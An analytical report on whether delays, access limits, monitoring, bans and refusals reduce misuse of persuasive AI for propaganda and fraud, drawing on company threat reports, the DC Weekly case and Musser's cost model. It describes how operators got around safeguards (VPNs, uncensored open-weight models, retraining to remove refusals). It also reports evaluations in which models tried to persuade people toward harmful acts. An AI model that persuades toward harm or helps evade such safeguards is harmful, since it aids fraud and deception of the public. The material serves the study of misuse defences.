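Warning the public is quick but has drawbacks. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that people would need to become more sceptical of what they read online. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information. Even a specific, well-timed warning can fail, as it did with the grandparent who was so sure the voice was their grandson's that they didn't believe the bank teller's warning.

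Testing is probably the best use of a delay in releasing a persuasive model. A developer could find out how the model affects people over repeated conversations, in different countries and among vulnerable users. This takes time. Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted 12 weeks, and AISI waited months to see how far its effects had faded. A 13-day preview would be too short for either.

The developer should also decide beforehand which results would change its plans. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or evidence of misuse might stop it from releasing the full GPT-2, but it didn't say how serious either would have to be. Outside testers may soften their reports if they fear losing early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends letting a neutral board choose who gets a model early, which would reduce that pressure.

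### How long a window can last

A delay loses most of its value once people can get a similar model elsewhere, which can happen through a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. Even without leaks, open-weight developers eventually catch up. If a company holds back a model for six months and an open-weight equivalent appears after four, the last two months protect people only from misusers who can't or won't run the open model.

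The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. But researchers mostly measure this lag on abilities such as coding and mathematics, and it may be shorter for persuasion. The *Science* experiments suggest that persuasion depends less on expensive pre-training than on post-training. Having a smaller budget may therefore limit developers less in persuasion than in coding, but they may not know how to reproduce OpenAI's post-training. A better estimate of the lag would require giving open and closed models the same persuasion test when each is released.

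The gap can vary considerably even within one field. Mythos Preview was far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the strongest public American and Chinese models, according to independent evaluations cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. But when the US government restricted two other Anthropic models in June 2026, the company objected that researchers could reproduce the behaviour at issue on several available models. Techopedia reported that one of these was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

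A delay most affects people who could use a published model but couldn't build one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A state propaganda office may be above it, but many fraudsters are probably inside it, so even a short delay could hold back some people who would do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that developers ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. A common rule could lengthen the delay, but only if every developer able to build a similar model followed it.

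## Whether access restrictions reduce misuse

Delaying access or checking customers is worthwhile only if it means fewer people are deceived or defrauded. The third premise in the case for restriction is that people denied access cannot get a near equivalent elsewhere at similar cost. If they can, restriction mostly moves misuse from one model to another.

### What proof would require

To show that a restriction reduced misuse, researchers would need a measure of misuse, a change in access, and a comparison group whose access stayed the same. No published study of persuasive AI seems to have all three.

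Measuring whether access restrictions reduce misuse would require data from beyond the developer's own service. If a company closes its API, misuse of that API falls to zero even if every scammer has moved to a competitor. Fraud reports to banks and the police would be a better measure, as would the number of fake accounts that social networks remove, although neither separates AI-written messages from the rest.

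A developer could create a comparison group when it introduces a new function. For example, it could allow automated calls to Canadian phone numbers six months before Australian ones. If reports of phone fraud then rose in Canada but not in Australia, that would be good evidence that withholding the function prevents fraud.

Developers have changed access many times without collecting evidence of the effect on misuse. Even if OpenAI had published misuse figures from before and after it ended its application reviews in 2022, they would have been hard to interpret because ChatGPT launched soon afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection often works best when few people know the details, which is a good reason for some secrecy. But a company could publish how many customers it bans, and how many of them come back, without explaining how it caught them.

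The best available evidence is a before-and-after study of one propaganda site. Company threat reports come next, because they document real misuse, though only the cases that companies caught. Cost models estimate what misuse would cost, and refusal tests check whether a model would assist with it. Both are less direct evidence because they don't measure what misusers do.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

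*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant the operators chose. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes sometimes appeared in published articles, and one of these notes named GPT-3.

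The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period beforehand, and its topics became more varied. To test whether the articles had become less persuasive, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

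Wack and colleagues measured the site's output before and after a clear change in access, but they had no comparison site, so they cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff. They measured the effect of gaining a model, not of losing one. If AI caused the whole increase and the operators had no substitute, taking it away would have cut the site's output by about 58%.

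A cut of that size might not have prevented much harm. The AI articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, and the site had filled its pages by copying articles before it had AI. The stories that spread were separate inventions, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that claim on social media.

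### What companies have caught

In 2026, OpenAI described ten operations in three threat reports: seven in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. The company banned the accounts in every case.

| Operation | Likely origin | Access route | Known reach or harm |
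|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency | Cambodia | ChatGPT accounts and one API customer | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own account |
| Fake law firms "recovering" losses for fraud victims | Cambodia | ChatGPT accounts | Thousands of dollars from some victims, by the scammers' own account |
| Consultancy offering paid work to US officials | China | ChatGPT accounts | No sign that anyone replied |
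| Defence of an alleged cult leader | Several countries | ChatGPT accounts | Few reactions on Facebook, some articles in Argentine news outlets |
| Pro-Russian articles about Africa | Russia | One ChatGPT account | Little on social media, articles on African news sites |
| Posts for the Rybar propaganda network | Russia | ChatGPT accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post |
| Campaigns against dissidents and Japan's prime minister | China | One ChatGPT account | Single-digit views for videos about the prime minister |
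| Comments blaming data centres for electricity prices | China | ChatGPT accounts | Little or none |
| Comments and cartoons about US tariffs | China | ChatGPT accounts | Little or none |
| Fake research institute | Russia | ChatGPT accounts | Few views per post, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels |

Only the fake dating agency used the API. The scammers bought social media advertisements that targeted Indonesian men and led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Once a target moved to the messaging app Telegram, he received automated replies generated through the API and messages from human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate demands for ever larger payments. Fraud like this depends on many separate conversations, and an API's biggest advantage over an app is in handling them.

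The other nine operations apparently used only consumer accounts. This is some evidence against the second premise, that the withheld route adds harm, at least for propaganda. But OpenAI may find misuse easier to spot in its own app than among API customers, who often have many users of their own.

Most of the propaganda reached few people, and the differences in reach do not seem to have come from the writing. The Rybar operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. One, published by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, published by an account with 827 followers, got 57. An AI developer can limit how many posts a campaign generates but has no control over how many followers it has. In China, the user who reported on campaigns against dissidents wrote that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts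 on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a network that ran influence campaigns for several clients. The network reached tens of thousands of authentic accounts in many countries and languages, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

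### Why detected cases do not give a misuse rate

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also contained ten cases, but matching counts don't show that misuse was the same in both years, because the counts also depend on how much misuse the company detected. Suppose a company finds 40 operations one year and 60 the next. If there were 100 each year, misuse stayed level and detection improved. If the company caught 40% each year, misuse rose from 100 operations to 150. If there were 400 the first year and 100 the second, misuse fell.

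Companies also catch an unrepresentative sample of misusers. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert operations, and more careful operators presumably don't share such documents with a chatbot. Some misusers are hard to identify even when a company sees their requests. OpenAI noted that some requests from the fake consultancy resembled plausible recruitment emails.

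Comparing models raises similar problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, which means using a model's output to train another.

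A low count of misusers on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected firms, would not by itself show that restriction works, because a model with few users will produce few misusers even if those users are no more honest than anyone else. If one user in 100,000 runs a covert campaign, a model with 10 million users will have about 100 such campaigns, and a model with 5,000 users will probably have none. Anthropic would have to publish each model's number of users before anyone could compare the rates of misuse.

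### Operators who run their own models

DC Weekly's history after 2023 is the best-documented example of substitution. The security company Recorded Future (2024) named John Mark Dougan, an American based in Moscow, as the site's reported owner. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that DC Weekly had close technical links to CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that published over 19,000 articles a month.

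Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that CopyCop very likely runs uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers instead of paying for a commercial API. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund the servers. The evidence includes a script that Dougan showed on French television and an article whose generated text mentions a January 2023 knowledge cutoff.

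Making a model uncensored can make it worse at following instructions, and some CopyCop sites published the new models' confused replies instead of articles. But the network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, and its stories still regularly spread across several social media platforms. Its models probably had only 8 billion parameters, but the *Science* experiments suggest that their small size need not have limited them much.

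It isn't clear that OpenAI's restrictions drove CopyCop away. Dougan publicly complained that Western models were biased against Russia. This suggests that the models' built-in behaviour bothered him more than any difficulty in getting an account.

A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign achieved very little, but probably more because social networks removed its accounts than because ChatGPT had refused to help. By the user's own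 count, the networks removed almost 200 accounts within days.

Not everyone switches to an open model. The operators who wrote about data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were freely available, and OpenAI could not tell why. They may have found ChatGPT more convenient, or better at American English. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, but these operators and those behind the fake institute got around the ban with VPNs, which hide a user's location. They put up with some inconvenience to keep using an American model.

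Restrictions that drive misusers to open models also hide them from investigators, because a developer has nothing to investigate when a propagandist runs Llama on a private server. OpenAI learned of the Chinese campaigns only because a participant used ChatGPT. Its investigation of the fake institute began with AI-generated posts and led to a website where 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere on the internet.

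### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a language model could save a propagandist who needs large numbers of short posts, and how much of that saving monitoring could take away. In his main scenario, a model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects each one. The costs are:

Cost of a post written by hand = w ÷ L

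Cost of a usable post from a model = (w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. Generating and reviewing a post is α times as fast as writing one, IC is the cost of running the model once, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use.

Musser took wages and working speeds from news reports about Russian propaganda offices. The wage, speeds and model cost used here are the midpoints of his ranges. A worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time costs 36.5 cents per post. Reviewing a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, so it costs 6.1 cents, and generating the draft costs another 1 cent. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents.

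Monitoring adds a further cost. If each draft has a probability λ of getting the account banned, and replacing the account costs P, the expected cost of each draft rises by P × λ. Musser assumes that replacing an account takes between half an hour and two hours, which costs $6.84 at the midpoint. The table applies his formula to a campaign of 10 million posts. He estimates that operations linked to three countries (Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) had each posted more than that on Twitter by December 2021.

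| Method | Usable drafts | Chance of a ban per draft | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | – | – | 36.5 cents | $3.65 million |
| Hosted model | 75% | None | 9.4 cents | $0.94 million |
| Hosted model | 75% | 0.1% | 10.3 cents | $1.03 million |
| Hosted model | 75% | 1% | 18.6 cents | $1.86 million |
| Hosted model | 75% | 3% | 36.8 cents | $3.68 million |
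| Open-weight model | 70% | None | 10.1 cents | $1.01 million |

If the hosted model were the only one available, good monitoring could remove all the advantage of using AI. The propagandist would go back to writing without AI once about 3% of drafts led to a ban. At that rate, monitoring would add about $2.7 million to the cost of the campaign.

The open-weight model limits how much monitoring can raise the propagandist's costs. It produces slightly fewer usable drafts than the hosted model, but nobody can ban him from using it, so he switches to it once more than about one hosted draft in 1,350 leads to a ban. Monitoring can therefore add at most 0.7 cents per post, or about $67,000 for the whole campaign, and better monitoring after he switches adds nothing more.

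Musser reaches a similar conclusion by averaging over 10,000 random combinations of values instead of using midpoints. He puts the maximum added cost for a campaign of this size below $250,000 if both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open model does 90% as well as the hosted one. He also gives $740,000 for models with success rates of 75% and 70%, but his formula and ranges seem to produce only about $100,000.

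Monitoring has more effect on small operators, because an open model takes some setting up. Musser calculates that if fine-tuning an open model costs $600, and an equally good hosted model bans the user once per 1,000 drafts, the open model is cheaper only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. A local campaigner with a few fake accounts would do better to stay with the hosted model and accept an occasional ban.

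The cost model leaves out the cost of fake accounts, which may be higher than the cost of writing, and its wage figures come from a handful of reports about one country. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method, although Musser doubts that they always do. Prices have fallen and AI models have improved since 2023, which probably makes both hosted and open models cheaper to use and further reduces how much monitoring can add to propagandists' costs. The calculation fits fraud less well, because a single conversation can earn thousands of dollars and a swindler might pay much more for a slightly better AI model.

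*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit in more general terms. Musser co-wrote it, so the two works are not independent. The 2023 paper divides an influence operation into four stages: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the posts reach an audience, and the audience believes them. Stricter access rules can interrupt the second stage, but a propagandist may be able to fine-tune a smaller model instead. The paper concludes that no single measure will be enough, and that many will work only if AI developers, social networks and governments cooperate.

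OpenAI's investigation of the pro-Russian articles about Africa is an example of such cooperation. It began with a tip from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages while OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account. Measures at the later stages also work no matter which model a propagandist uses. In 2019, a student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests that block automated submissions, as Anderljung and Hazell recount.

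### Refusals compared with access limits

Access limits depend on who the customer is, but a developer can also train a model to refuse a particular request from any user, anonymous or verified, in the app or through the API. This can be done without inconveniencing people who ask for something else.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether models refuse to attempt persuasion. Researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model that starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each reply is an attempt at persuasion. The test has 100 statements in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. It counts attempts whether or not they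 would succeed, so researchers don't have to try persuading real people to commit crimes.

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (August 2025) reported that many models that would refuse to help with a crime would try to persuade someone else to commit it. Even Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of the most harmful cases. The researchers told Google about their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the latest version of the model already attempted such persuasion at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

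*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of the plainly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's result didn't depend much on the dramatic wording of the prompt. It still tried in 75% of cases after the researchers removed the instruction to persuade as if its life depended on it and the mention of a research study.

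Two companies had nearly eliminated a dangerous behaviour that a third had allowed to return. This is good evidence that training can produce reliable refusals, but refusals have the same weakness as access limits, because someone refused by GPT-5.1 could have used Gemini 3 Pro without having to run a model at home. Scores rose and fell from one Gemini version to the next with no clear trend, so these results are a poor guide to how Gemini 4 behaves. Anyone who can train a model further can also remove its refusals.

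Most propaganda is milder than the plainly harmful statements in the test. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control, and real operators often ask for even milder content. In the case OpenAI reported in June 2026, its models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which an honest campaigner might also have requested.

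### The evidence for each measure

No one has measured whether delaying an API reduces misuse. The fake dating agency used an API to automate conversations, so a delay could plausibly reduce that kind of fraud. It would have done little against the other nine operations in OpenAI's reports, which used ChatGPT accounts.

Identity verification makes a ban more expensive to get round. If a new account cost $100 in Musser's calculation, perhaps because the propagandist had to pay to use someone's ID, an account ban for one draft in every 500 would cancel the savings from using a hosted model. When a new account costs $6.84, it takes a ban for one draft in every 34. But verification does not raise the limit set by a free open model, which would still be 0.7 cents per post, so it should work best against people who can't or won't run their own model. OpenAI's identity checks cover organisations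 that use its API, but nearly all the operators it caught were using consumer accounts.

Rate limits are unlikely to affect most propaganda unless they are very strict. The organisers of the campaign for the alleged cult leader wanted each fake account to post 20 times a day. Fifty accounts would need 1,000 posts a day, or about 40,000 tokens. A deep research customer on the lowest paid tier could use five times that in a minute. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many small businesses.

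Bans stop the accounts involved, and an investigation can expose a whole operation, as it did with the fake institute. It is much less clear whether bans stop the operators, because companies rarely report what the operators did afterwards. After journalists and researchers exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the people behind it quickly set up similar sites. One of the Chinese networks that OpenAI described in June 2026 shared images with an operation the company had disclosed in October 2025, although OpenAI considered the link inconclusive.

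Refusals have the best experimental support, because researchers can give many models the same requests and count how often each one refuses. They are the most promising measure against incitement to violence and other requests that hardly any honest person would make. Nobody has shown that refusals reduce the number of people recruited or deceived. In the one case where a campaign can be followed after a model refused to help, its organisers continued without the model.
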